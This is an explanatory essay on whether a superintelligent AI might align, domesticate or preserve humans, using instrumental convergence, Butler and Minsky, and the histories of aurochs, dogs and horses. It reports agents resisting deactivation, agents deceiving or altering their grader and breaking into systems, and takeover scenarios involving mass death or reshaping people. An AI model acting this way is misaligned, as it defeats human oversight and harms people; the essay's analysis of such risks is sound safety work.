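# Could a highly capable AI align humans to its own ends, and would it have reasons to keep them?

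## When a stronger party keeps a weaker one

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence's goals and conduct serve human ends. Developers do this mostly by training, rewarding a system for some outputs and penalising it for others until it behaves roughly as they intended. An AI more capable than people could in principle train them towards its own ends in turn, by changing what they want, believe or do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion among the ways a power-seeking AI could get people to work for it, all of which people already use on each other. Whether the AI would also have reasons to keep people alive depends on how useful they would be to it, what it could use instead, and whether it valued them for anything besides their work.

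As the stronger party, humans have bred and trained dogs, horses and cattle for thousands of years, and have mostly kept the animals that served a purpose. There is less precedent for a weaker party setting the goals of a much stronger one, as humans would be doing if they aligned a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than humans at almost every task. The computer scientist Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that even giving such an AI sensible instructions would be difficult, whether or not it wanted to follow them.

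AI can steer people without being superintelligent or having a plan. Recommender systems and generative models already filter the ideas that reach people, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how this could cause a society's goals to drift without any AI seizing control. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) raises a similar risk for individuals, who may move away from their own ideals as they and their AI agents adapt to each other.

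A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) also describes a wider sense, in which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. An AI that faithfully served a tyrant would be misaligned only in the wider sense. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use the narrower sense and treat such cases as misuse.

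Even in the narrower sense, misalignment can be minor. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. That could do real harm but, unlike a takeover, it poses no threat to humanity's future. In a takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* excludes from this definition any power that AIs acquire by making deals with people and largely honouring them. Disempowerment means that people lose control over their future, whether or not they survive, and extinction means that every human is dead.

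### Why very different goals lead to the same means

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a further goal, as a person might want a ladder to reach a roof.

Suppose an AI's only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, and it neither likes nor dislikes people. More computers would give it more digits, so it has a reason to acquire chips, energy and land. It would stop calculating if its operators switched it off or retrained it to pursue a different goal, such as writing poetry, so it has a reason to prevent both. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips or cure cancer would have the same reasons.

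In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that agents with a wide range of final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, and calls this instrumental convergence. He lists five such intermediate goals: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. People matter to such an agent because they might interfere with it and because they use, and are made of, materials it could put to other purposes. They might also do useful work, which would give the agent an instrumental reason to keep them.

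Critics mostly accept that power would help with many goals, but doubt that an AI would therefore pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help with most of what people want, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness and the welfare of others. An argument for catastrophe would have to establish the much stronger claim that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering everyone.

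In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the idea with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices rational planning alone would make more likely. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that open up more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. For example, an AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be slowed down by stopping to gather resources. Gallow also notes that being a billionaire would help with many people's goals, but few try to become one because trying would mean giving up too much.

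Carlsmith answers the billionaire point by noting that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power an agent seeks depends on the downsides of getting it, and for a very capable AI those could be small. Gallow replies to this kind of argument that a downside is just something an agent does not want, so nobody can call the downsides small without assuming something about the AI's desires. That is logically fair, but developers do not pick goals at random. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that developers have strong incentives to build AIs with goals that have no limits in time or space, and for such goals extreme amounts of resources help more than moderate amounts.

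Current systems also provide some evidence. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted deactivation. It argues that this behaviour doesn't require a survival instinct, only a goal, suitable tools and some awareness of the situation. The settings were adversarial, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort working out how their grader operated and deceiving or altering it. About 700 joined in breaking into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

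Much of this dispute is about whether an AI would try to take over. Once an AI is already the stronger party, the argument that people are in danger needs only a weaker premise, that the AI has some other use for the energy, land and materials they depend on. The bank robbery example still matters, since a powerful AI that valued people's welfare would leave those resources to them.

### Why intelligence does not bring care with it

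Some people think a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to value people's lives for their own sake. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues quote her remark in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025).

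The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Intelligence in this sense is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent can apply that skill to anything. Carlsmith illustrates the point with a version of chess in which the aim is to lose. An AI built to play it would get better at losing as it became more intelligent, and would never discover that it ought to be trying to win.

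The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and values are possible, and some of them could still be very unlikely in practice. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what it learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Even if this is right, the values that come with evolved intelligence serve the organism that has them. They need not include concern for another species, which is what people would need from a stronger party.

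Training on human writing is a more promising source of care. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons, so a language model can know what people value. It is much less clear whether that knowledge governs what an agent does when its goal conflicts with those values, and the OpenAI agents that worked on fooling their grader are a reason for doubt. An AI may care about people because of how developers trained it, but nobody should count on intelligence alone to produce that care.

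### What would make people worth keeping

These pieces fit into a simple account. An AI that acts only on its own goals, and has the power to decide, keeps people as long as

usefulness + care + what others would pay > upkeep.

Upkeep includes the food, energy and land needed to keep people alive, any delay to the AI's projects, and the risk that people will interfere. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for 8 billion people, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book that warns of extinction. Growing their food takes much more solar energy than that.

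A person's usefulness to the AI has to be measured against the best substitute it could make from the same resources. Suppose a person lives on 100 watts and does a job that a machine could do equally well on 10. However valuable the job is, the person is worth only 10 watts to the AI, because a machine could replace them using that much. Keeping the person takes 100 watts, enough to run ten of the machines. If no machine could do the job, the person would be worth as much as the job itself. So once a good enough substitute exists, people can be worth less to the AI than the resources needed to keep them, even if they are productive or indispensable by today's standards.

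An AI might keep people because it cares about them, meaning that it values their lives or welfare apart from their use. If it doesn't care, it might still keep them because someone else does and can offer it something in return. Redwood Research includes aliens that the AI might eventually meet among those who could make such an offer.

Even if keeping people took very little, an AI would still need a reason to do it. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house would take almost no effort, yet hardly anyone does it, because they have no reason to. Redwood Research agrees that if AIs held all the power and had no motive to keep people, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of machine industry expanding very fast across the land, energy and materials that people live on. It disagrees with the book about how likely a sufficient motive is. Redwood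 estimates that keeping people would take such a small share of what such an AI would eventually control that a tiny amount of care or payment could be enough, and that some such motive is more likely than not.

This is a tally of considerations rather than a proof, and nobody knows how to measure an AI's care and a hectare of farmland in the same units. The care term can also be negative, if training leaves an AI with desires about people that are bad for them. Several AIs racing each other might each be unable to spare the resources to keep people, even if any one of them would do so without rivals. And the inequality describes an AI that has already won. During a takeover, killing large numbers of people might improve an AI's chances, even if it would have kept them afterwards.

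What an AI gains or loses by keeping people can also change, which is a particular weakness of relying on usefulness. Bostrom warned that an AI that cooperates with people for instrumental reasons would turn on them as soon as it expected to do better by destroying them. An AI that cared about people would not turn on them for that reason, at least while its goals stayed the same.

### Three questions about survival

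The question of whether an AI would keep humans can mean at least three things: whether some humans would survive, whether the people now alive would survive, and whether those people would live freely and well.

The reasons above for keeping people may not apply to everyone, so humanity could survive even if many people die. An AI might want ten thousand people for some purpose and have no use for more. Redwood Research estimates deaths and extinction separately, and puts the expected share of living people who die in a takeover well above the chance of extinction.

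Discussions of AI risk often blur these distinctions. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose to use "existential risk" primarily for extinction, and they read Carlsmith as ultimately concerned with extinction. But Carlsmith's 2021 report counts the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as a catastrophe in its own right, with extinction as one route to it. By that standard, a world where people were well fed but had permanently and unintentionally lost any say over anything would be a catastrophe, even though humanity had survived.

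Whether an AI has kept people alive also depends on the definition of death, especially if the AI aligns people by altering them. Redwood Research counts it as death if an AI changes someone into an extremely different person without informed consent, for instance by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it, though a census would count the same people as alive.

A stronger party can keep a weaker one in large numbers and still keep it badly, as people often do with egg-laying hens. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth, with more than 20 billion alive at any time, because they are useful to people. They are also a product of domestication, in which a stronger party lastingly changes a population by controlling its breeding, food and movement. Their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, lays perhaps a dozen eggs a year. A modern laying hen lays around 300, often in a cage with about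 a sheet of paper's worth of floor space per bird.

Farmers do not wait for a hen to stop laying before they send her to slaughter. They do it after a year and a half or two, when a younger bird would turn the same feed into more eggs. Male chicks of laying breeds could grow up for meat, but breeds developed for meat put on weight much faster on the same feed, so in most countries hatcheries kill the males within a day or so of hatching. In both cases the bird loses to a substitute made from the same resources. The chicken's survival as a species looks very secure, most individual birds die young, and hardly anyone would say that a caged hen lives freely or well. (Wild relatives can do worse still: the aurochs, the ancestor of cattle, died out while cattle multiplied.)

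*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives several cases of the strong living off the weak, including feudal lords who took tribute from their serfs. A lord had good reason to keep his serfs, but they were not free. Lo and Zhao built a model to examine Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. In the model, AIs that cannot recover from failures without human help never drive the human population to zero, even when too little of what the AIs do benefits people for the population to grow.

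People could also live well without living freely. The forum post *Are we the Wolves now?* imagines an AI that controls human reproduction and selects for calm temperaments, as breeders have done with some dogs. The descendants would be easier to manage and more content. They might sincerely say that they lived well, and the rule that forced rewiring counts as death would not cover them, because the AI would only have chosen who was born, without altering anyone already alive.

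## 1863 to 1970: from Butler's horses to Minsky's pets

The idea that machines might look after people because the machines needed them is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer who had been reading Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life and concluded that people were already building the creatures that would succeed them as the dominant ones.

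### Butler's argument from dependence

Butler starts from the speed at which machines improve. Natural selection changes plants and animals slowly, but machines change quickly because people keep the useful ones and build better versions. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humans. Over the ages, he thought, people would become the inferior race, and would be to machines what "the horse and the dog are to man".

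Butler did not think this would be so bad. Machines would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. He argued that if every animal in Great Britain except humans died while the country was cut off from the rest of the world, huge numbers of people would die too, and that machines would do at least as badly without people. He inferred that machines would treat people kindly, as people treat their livestock. He claimed that people are on the whole very kind to horses, dogs, cattle and sheep, and even that eating meat has made animals happier overall. Because machines could not eat people, he thought domesticated humans would be better off than sheep, and probably better off than they had been in the wild.

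Butler writes that machines depend on people for the survival of their kind only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". A few sentences earlier he had written that producing young machines would remain "always in our hands", so he contradicts himself on the most important point. He thought self-reproducing machines were very remote, but he also saw that they might come because people want them. Machines were already helping to make other machines in 1863, and he joked that people would like nothing more than "a fertile union between two steam engines".

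Butler ends by calling for war to the death against the machines, with every one of them destroyed. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he says, then people are already slaves and have accepted it. This is an odd conclusion from someone who has just described a comfortable domestication. It makes sense if he thought the comfort would not last or was not enough, but he doesn't say which.

The letter is partly a joke, with a long footnote on the vestigial organs of tobacco pipes. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, notes that commentators disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin or criticise him. In 1865 Butler tried out a very different view, that machines are extra limbs people have added to their bodies. On that view, the question of whether machines would keep people doesn't arise, because it only applies to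 machines that pursue goals of their own.

### What changed in *Erewhon*

Butler expanded the letter for a London journal and then worked it into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery. The chapters present a treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, whose fictional author persuaded the country to destroy the machines. In a preface to the novel, Butler regretted that some reviewers had read these chapters as mockery of Darwin.

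The treatise repeats the comforting argument almost word for word, but attributes it to other people, who seem inclined to acquiesce in "so dishonourable a future". They expect the machines to rule "with a rod of iron", though not to eat anyone. They see "reason to hope" that the machines will be kind, whereas Butler had earlier called kind treatment reasonable to suppose. The treatise's author objects that it would be dishonourable for people to rank no higher beside machines than animals do beside people, however comfortable they were.

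In 1863 Butler had imagined machines free of jealousy, avarice and ambition, with more self-control than people, but *The Book of the Machines* doubts that it will ever be safe to put much trust in any machine's moral sense. It fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine. It argues for destroying the most advanced ones while people still can, although it admits that they are harmless.

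Machine reproduction seems closer too. Butler grants in the novel that machines have only "the germ of a true reproductive system", but points out that they only recently acquired the beginnings of a mouth and stomach. A single machine would not have to build a complete copy of itself. Bees help plants to reproduce, and in ant colonies only specialised members reproduce, so an economy of machines could count as reproducing if some of them built the others. On this view, machines would need people for fewer and fewer tasks, and there might be no obvious date when they stopped needing people altogether.

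George Eliot imagined the end of that process in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts how her narrator foresees machines that can supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and so no longer need humans for the three services Butler had relied on. Less skilled workers become redundant, then the most highly skilled, and eventually humans die out.

### Where the argument from dependence fails

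Butler was right that depending on others is a reason to preserve them. A machine that cannot get fuel or spare parts without people would be foolish to wipe them out, and today's AI systems still need people to make their chips and run their power stations. But such a machine would need only enough people to do the work. Butler's thought experiment removes every animal in Britain at once, so it doesn't show that each animal was needed, and the country would have coped with losing a few thousand sheep.

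The step from dependence to kindness is much weaker. A party that depends on workers has a reason to treat them in whatever way gets the work done without too much effort or expense. That can mean kindness, as when a farmer rests a tired horse, or it can mean confinement. Dependence can even make the treatment worse, because anyone who relies heavily on workers, as slave owners did, has a reason to stop them from leaving or refusing to work.

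Machines' dependence on people can also end, and both sides may have reasons to end it. Factory owners want machines that need less labour. People can switch off an AI that relies on them for power and repairs, which gives the AI a reason to find another source of both.

Butler's letter suggested that clocks might go extinct once everyone used watches. The clocks would still tell the time as well as ever, but watches would be doing their job. Much the same happened to working horses when engines replaced them.

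### From working animals to pets

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, repeated Butler's prediction in 1951 without Butler's reassurance. In the talk "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, people should expect the machines to take control in the way that *Erewhon* describes. He did not say what the machines would do with people afterwards. In a radio broadcast the same year, he said that people would feel greatly humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. This concern is closer to the complaint about dishonour in *Erewhon* than to a fear of extinction.

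By 1970 people were starting to worry about their own dependence on machines. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach (1970) reported for *Life* magazine on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute and interviewed Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI at MIT. Darrach quotes Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though other researchers thought fifteen years was more realistic. Minsky expected such a machine to educate itself to genius level within months.

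Minsky objected to unplugging the computer as a safeguard, because switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy "is like cutting off its food supply". Butler's Erewhonian had similarly warned that giving up steam suddenly would be like doubling the population without adding any food. But Butler had also counted on the machines needing people, and Minsky did not. He told Darrach that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

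A working horse is useful enough to justify its upkeep, but most pets are not. People keep pets because they love them or enjoy having them around. In the inequality given earlier, the pet's usefulness is small, so its owner's care has to cover most of the upkeep. A better substitute is less of a threat to a pet than to a working horse or a laying hen. Hardly anyone replaces a much-loved old dog because a younger one would be more useful for the same amount of food.

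A pet's disadvantage is that its owner doesn't need it and loses little if they stop wanting one. People also keep only as many pets as they like, and often decide which of them may breed. Minsky gave no reason to expect computers to want human pets at all, so he was right to say that being kept as pets would take luck.

### Would a kind owner be enough?

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would be slaves even if the AI happened to be fond of all of them and stayed that way. He relies on republicanism, a theory of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to develop. On the more familiar view, negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want. Republicans think that people are free only if nobody dominates them. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere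 arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them.

*Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of freedom, which requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no penalty. In another of Pettit's examples, which suits Butler even better, a rider may leave the reins slack and let a horse go where it likes, but the horse is not free, because the rider can pull on them at any moment. By this standard, Butler's domesticated humans would be unfree even if the machines treated them kindly.

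Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only for their own good, but a benevolent dictator does that too. It might ask people what they wanted and carry out their wishes. Sparrow replies that a government can rule this way without dominating its citizens only because they can ultimately overthrow it, and that people could not overthrow a superintelligence. The usual republican remedy for an institution that dominates people is to reform it, for instance by restricting its mandate or replacing its officials. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds that this would not help if the domination comes from the gap in ability, because the gap would remain after the reform.

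Designers might instead try to guarantee that the AI never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow says it would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI could not even want to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a system, or that it would count as an agent if they did. Making its desires permanent would also make permanent any mistakes in its idea of what is good for people. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

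Some people wouldn't mind losing this kind of freedom if they lived comfortably. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that people want to be the family pet "and be taken care of all the time".

Morgan Luck (2024) gives the best answer to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepting that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denying that this must be bad. Luck applies Sparrow's argument to an all-powerful and perfectly good God. Such a God could interfere whenever it chose, and nobody could overthrow it or meet it as an equal. If Sparrow is right, everyone who values freedom should hope that God does not exist, but many people who value freedom do not hope this.

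An atheist could accept that result, so Luck has a more persuasive secular example. In it, humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. Humans go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless their friendly AI can act against human interests and stop them. An AI that stops them dominates people, but it is clearly better to have than one that can't. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could stop them for the right reasons. He compares this to parenting, where arbitrary power over children makes it possible to care for them properly.

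This is a good reply to the claim that domination by an AI would always be a disaster. Sparrow partly concedes the point, since he allows that people might sometimes have reason to agree to become an AI's pets. The argument is weaker as a reason to welcome such an AI. Parents answer to the law, and their power fades as their children grow up, but nobody could correct a superintelligence that misjudged when to step in, and people might not even be able to tell that it had. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. He claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom would not by itself make its existence bad.

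Much also depends on the alternative. Sparrow would prefer that nobody ever build a superintelligence, so that nobody has to live under one. But if someone is going to build it, the alternative to an AI that rules kindly may be an AI that obeys. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that the humans controlling an aligned AI powerful enough to dominate humanity would hold an unparalleled concentration of power. Everyone else would live at their discretion, which is also domination in Pettit's sense. Human rulers grow old and fall out with each other, but it is not obvious how much this would help if they had such an AI on their side.

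## What domestication did to aurochs, wolves and horses

Domestication had mixed results for aurochs, wolves and horses, although Butler thought people treated their animals well enough to make it a comfortable fate. The aurochs died out while its domesticated descendants, cattle, spread across the world. Wolves survived alongside dogs. Working horses multiplied for as long as people needed them, then lost most of their numbers within about fifty years.

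### Aurochs and cattle

The aurochs was a wild ox that lived across Europe, Asia and North Africa. Bulls stood nearly two metres tall and weighed about a tonne, according to the Natural History Museum in London. People hunted aurochs long before they kept any. Domestication began about 10,500 years ago in the eastern Mediterranean, and seems to have happened separately in the Indus Valley about 9,000 years ago, where it produced the humped cattle called zebu.

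Cattle domestication started with very few animals. In *The genomic natural history of the aurochs* (2024), Rossi, Sinding and colleagues analysed 38 ancient genomes and found four aurochs populations: European, Southwest Asian, North Asian and South Asian. They concluded that the first herders captured a small number of animals from the Southwest Asian population. Bollongino and colleagues had estimated in 2012 that humpless cattle descend from only about 80 females. Dan Bradley, who led the 2024 research, said the wild ox must have been highly dangerous, which would explain why people tamed so few (SciTechDaily, *Ancient DNA Reveals Aurochs Wild Legacy in Modern Cattle*). Herders later took their cattle to other regions, where the cows mated with wild bulls, so today's cattle carry ancestry from all four populations.

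Cattle have done very well, judged by their numbers. There were about 1.5 billion of them in 2021, and they make up about a third of the weight of all mammals on Earth, according to Scimex's *Genes from cattle's ancient wild relatives reveal the complex history*. Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that livestock of all kinds make up nearly 60% of that weight, people a bit over a third, and wild land mammals only about 2%.

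The wild aurochs meanwhile declined because of hunting, farming and competition with cattle. It was probably extinct in Britain by about 3,000 years ago and in Hungary by the thirteenth century, according to GBIF's *Bos primigenius Bojanus, 1827*, an entry in a biodiversity database. In much of central Europe it disappeared as people cleared large forests between the ninth and twelfth centuries. Discover Wildlife says that competition with people and livestock also split the remaining aurochs into separate populations, which made recovery harder.

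The last known herd of aurochs lived in the Jaktorów forest in Poland, where powerful people tried to save it. Hunting them had become a privilege of nobles and then of royalty. King Sigismund I, who reigned until 1548, gave the herd special protection, with year-round food and care (Słomski, 2011, *The Ancient Aurochs*). Royal inspectors counted the animals and reported on what was killing them. In 1599 they found only 24, and recommended grazing fewer domestic cattle in the forest, building sheds, laying out food and curbing hunting (Kitchen, 2023, *The Aurochs Through Time*). By 1602 there were three bulls and one cow. Hunters told the inspectors that many of the others had died of a disease caught from cattle.

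Another royal decree ordered urgent protection for the aurochs, but the last bull died in 1620 and the last cow in 1627. IFLScience's *In 1627 a Polish Forest Saw the Last Living Aurochs* says she died of natural causes.

The kings of Poland wanted the aurochs alive, but farmers wanted the same meadows for their cattle, and royal orders did not keep the cattle out. Likewise, one friendly AI among several might not be enough to protect people. A population of only four can also die out through bad luck, however much its protector cares.

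### Whether domestication caused the extinction

Wild aurochs and domestic cattle coexisted for about 10,000 years, so domestication alone cannot have wiped out the aurochs. Aurochs on the Danish islands never had to compete with cattle. They died out there between 8,000 and 7,500 years ago, after the sea level rose and well over a thousand years before farmers brought cattle to Denmark.

The aurochs could easily have died out even if nobody had tamed one. Nobody domesticated the bison, Europe's other kind of wild cattle, but hunters had killed the last wild ones by 1927. The species exists today only because zoos and private owners bred from a few captive survivors.

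Having domesticated relatives did not help wild aurochs and probably hastened their extinction. Cattle ate the same food in the same places and passed on their diseases. They also supplied people with meat and leather, so few people lost anything they needed when the wild herds disappeared.

An AI that kept only some people could have a similar effect on the rest. If a trained and carefully bred population did everything the AI needed people for, everyone else would have nothing to offer it but would still take up land.

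The wild aurochs is extinct, but its domesticated descendants, cattle, are numerous. As with hens, large numbers have not meant long lives. Cattle can live for about 20 years, but people slaughter around 900,000 a day, which is more than a fifth of the world's herd every year.

Domestication also changed the animals themselves, as early farmers bred from the calm and obedient cattle. In 2021, Balcarcel and colleagues compared skulls and found that cattle have brains about a quarter smaller than those of aurochs, allowing for body size. Bulls bred for fighting had lost the least, and dairy cattle, which people handle much more, had lost more. This is a drastic side effect of making an animal easier to manage, though a smaller brain doesn't have to mean a worse life.

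Breeders have tried to reverse some of these changes. In the 1920s the German zoo director Heinz Heck began crossing cattle breeds to produce something like an aurochs. Dutch conservationists later released herds of Heck cattle at Oostvaardersplassen, a nature reserve, and left them to look after themselves. Large numbers starved in the cold winters of 2005 and 2010. As GBIF notes, breeding an animal that looks like an aurochs doesn't give it the genes of one. An AI that had stored human DNA might do better at bringing humans back, but that wouldn't help the people who had died.

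### Wolves and dogs

Wolves started to become dogs at least 15,000 years ago, and possibly much earlier. One theory is that people raised captured pups. Another is that bolder wolves began feeding on scraps around human camps, and their descendants grew tamer because tamer wolves got more food. If so, nobody planned the domestication of dogs, and the wolves started it because each step toward people got them more food. People could likewise come to depend on AI without anyone planning it, because each step benefits them.

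There are now several hundred million dogs and perhaps 200,000 to 250,000 grey wolves. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that the world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals combined.

Wild wolves have survived, unlike wild aurochs, but for most of recorded history this was not because people wanted them to. Hunters wiped them out in Britain, in most of western Europe and almost everywhere in the United States outside Alaska, mainly because wolves ate livestock. They lasted in mountains, forests and the far north, where fewer people wanted to farm. In recent decades they have returned to parts of Europe and the United States under legal protection that exists largely because some people value wolves for their own sake.

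So a species can survive a stronger one by staying out of its way, at least while it has somewhere to go. People could survive a misaligned AI this way only if the AI had no use for some of the places where people can live. If machine industry kept expanding, it would eventually leave no such places.

Dogs are the clearest example of a stronger party changing what a weaker one wants. In 2003 Miklósi and colleagues taught dogs and hand-raised wolves to get meat out of a container, then secretly made the task impossible. The dogs soon turned to look at the person behind them, while the wolves mostly kept trying. A dog's readiness to look to people for help suits both sides, as long as the people are there and willing to give it.

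Selective breeding can produce tameness quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing only the tamest as parents. By the tenth generation, about 18% of the pups whined for attention and licked people as dogs do. The foxes came from fur farms, where earlier breeding had probably already made them somewhat tamer. Ten human generations would take about 250 years, so an AI that wanted faster results would presumably try persuasion first.

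The question of whether wolves would have agreed to domestication came up in 2025 in the comments on *The Problem*, an essay by Bensinger, Howe and colleagues (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay argues that superintelligence would very probably kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods.

One side opened the exchange by arguing that people destroyed the habitats of monkeys and apes because they had other plans for the land, without wishing the animals any harm. The other side replied that people spend more than a billionth of their resources on monkeys, and that an AI that cared about people even that much might not let them go extinct.

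A defender of the essay's position then said that if somebody proposed putting humanity where wolves were 20,000 years ago, to be penned in, controlled and altered to suit a higher power, everyone else would be right to be suspicious. The commenter added that the wolves of that time would not have endorsed what became of wolves and dogs. Another participant answered that the sceptic in the discussion had never called such a future acceptable and thought it would be very bad, mainly because misaligned AIs would control nearly all the resources. The sceptic had only denied that the treatment of monkeys was evidence for extinction.

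Both sides could be right, because one was talking about whether people would live and the other about whether they would want the life they got. The imagined verdict of ancient wolves doesn't settle whether that life would be good. Someone from the year 1000 would probably be appalled by much of modern life, and few people now think that makes modern life a mistake. The contentment of modern dogs doesn't settle it either, since people bred dogs to be content with people. The wolf's case is worrying because someone else chose the direction of the change for their own benefit.

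Selective breeding has often been bad for dogs. Many pugs and bulldogs struggle to breathe because people bred them for flat faces. Their owners may love them, but breeders still put the dogs' looks ahead of their health. An AI that was fond of people might likewise exaggerate some human feature it liked, even if this harmed them.

Dogs have also lost jobs to machines. British cooks once kept a breed called the turnspit dog, which ran inside a wheel to turn roasting meat. Mechanical devices replaced it, and the breed had died out by about 1900. Dogs in general were at much less risk of dying out, partly because people liked having them around. Most dogs also live loose around villages and towns rather than as pets, so their survival doesn't depend on an owner deciding they are worth feeding.

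### The rise and fall of the working horse

For people who work for a living, horses are a closer parallel than dogs. The first big machines made more work for horses. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses had to haul them to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, and peaked at around 26 million in the 1910s. Then cars, lorries and tractors replaced them, and by 1960 there were about 3 million. The horse's first seventy years alongside steam engines were a very poor guide to its future.

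In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark describes the same decline in England. The number of working horses there peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below 2 million by 1924. Clark points out that all these horses could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed, let alone for breeding replacements.

If a tractor can do a day's ploughing for 40 pence, no farmer will pay more than that for a horse to do it, even if the horse costs 60 pence a day to keep. Around 1915, American farmers used roughly a quarter of the country's cropland to feed horses and mules, and tractors freed that land for other crops.

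In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses. He expected people to become less important to production as computers took over mental tasks, just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses on farms. If he was right, accepting lower pay would protect workers only up to a point, because wages can fall below the cost of food and housing. Economists have since tried to model how far wages would fall once computers can copy human work.

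*The Problem* says that people replaced horses with cars and turned the surplus into glue, rather than continuing to trade with them. Owners did send many horses to slaughter, but they also went on breeding some. The number of horses fell from 26 million to 3 million over 45 years, which is only about 5% a year. Horses can live for 20 years or more, so old age alone would have reduced their numbers about that fast if owners had stopped breeding them altogether.

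For people, it would matter a great deal whether the population fell through killing or through fewer births. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, says that a collapse like the one horses went through, with more than 80% of the population gone, would be the worst thing in human history. That is clearly true if an AI killed four people in five. It is less clear if the AI discouraged people from having children and everyone already alive lived out a full life, even though the population would shrink just as far and might eventually disappear.

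The number of horses in the United States has recovered somewhat, to between 6 and 7 million, though this figure is not strictly comparable with the one for 1960. Most are kept for riding, racing and company. As people got richer, more of them could afford an animal they didn't need. Redwood Research's argument about AI similarly relies on people taking up a tiny share of what a very rich AI would control.

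If Anyone Builds It replies that horses have been lucky not to face stronger competition. If people could buy an artificial horse that was cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate, even fewer real ones would be left. An AI that liked human company might similarly design something whose company it liked better. This is a good objection if the AI valued only what people did for it, but a weaker one if it cared about the people themselves, as owners care about a much-loved old dog.

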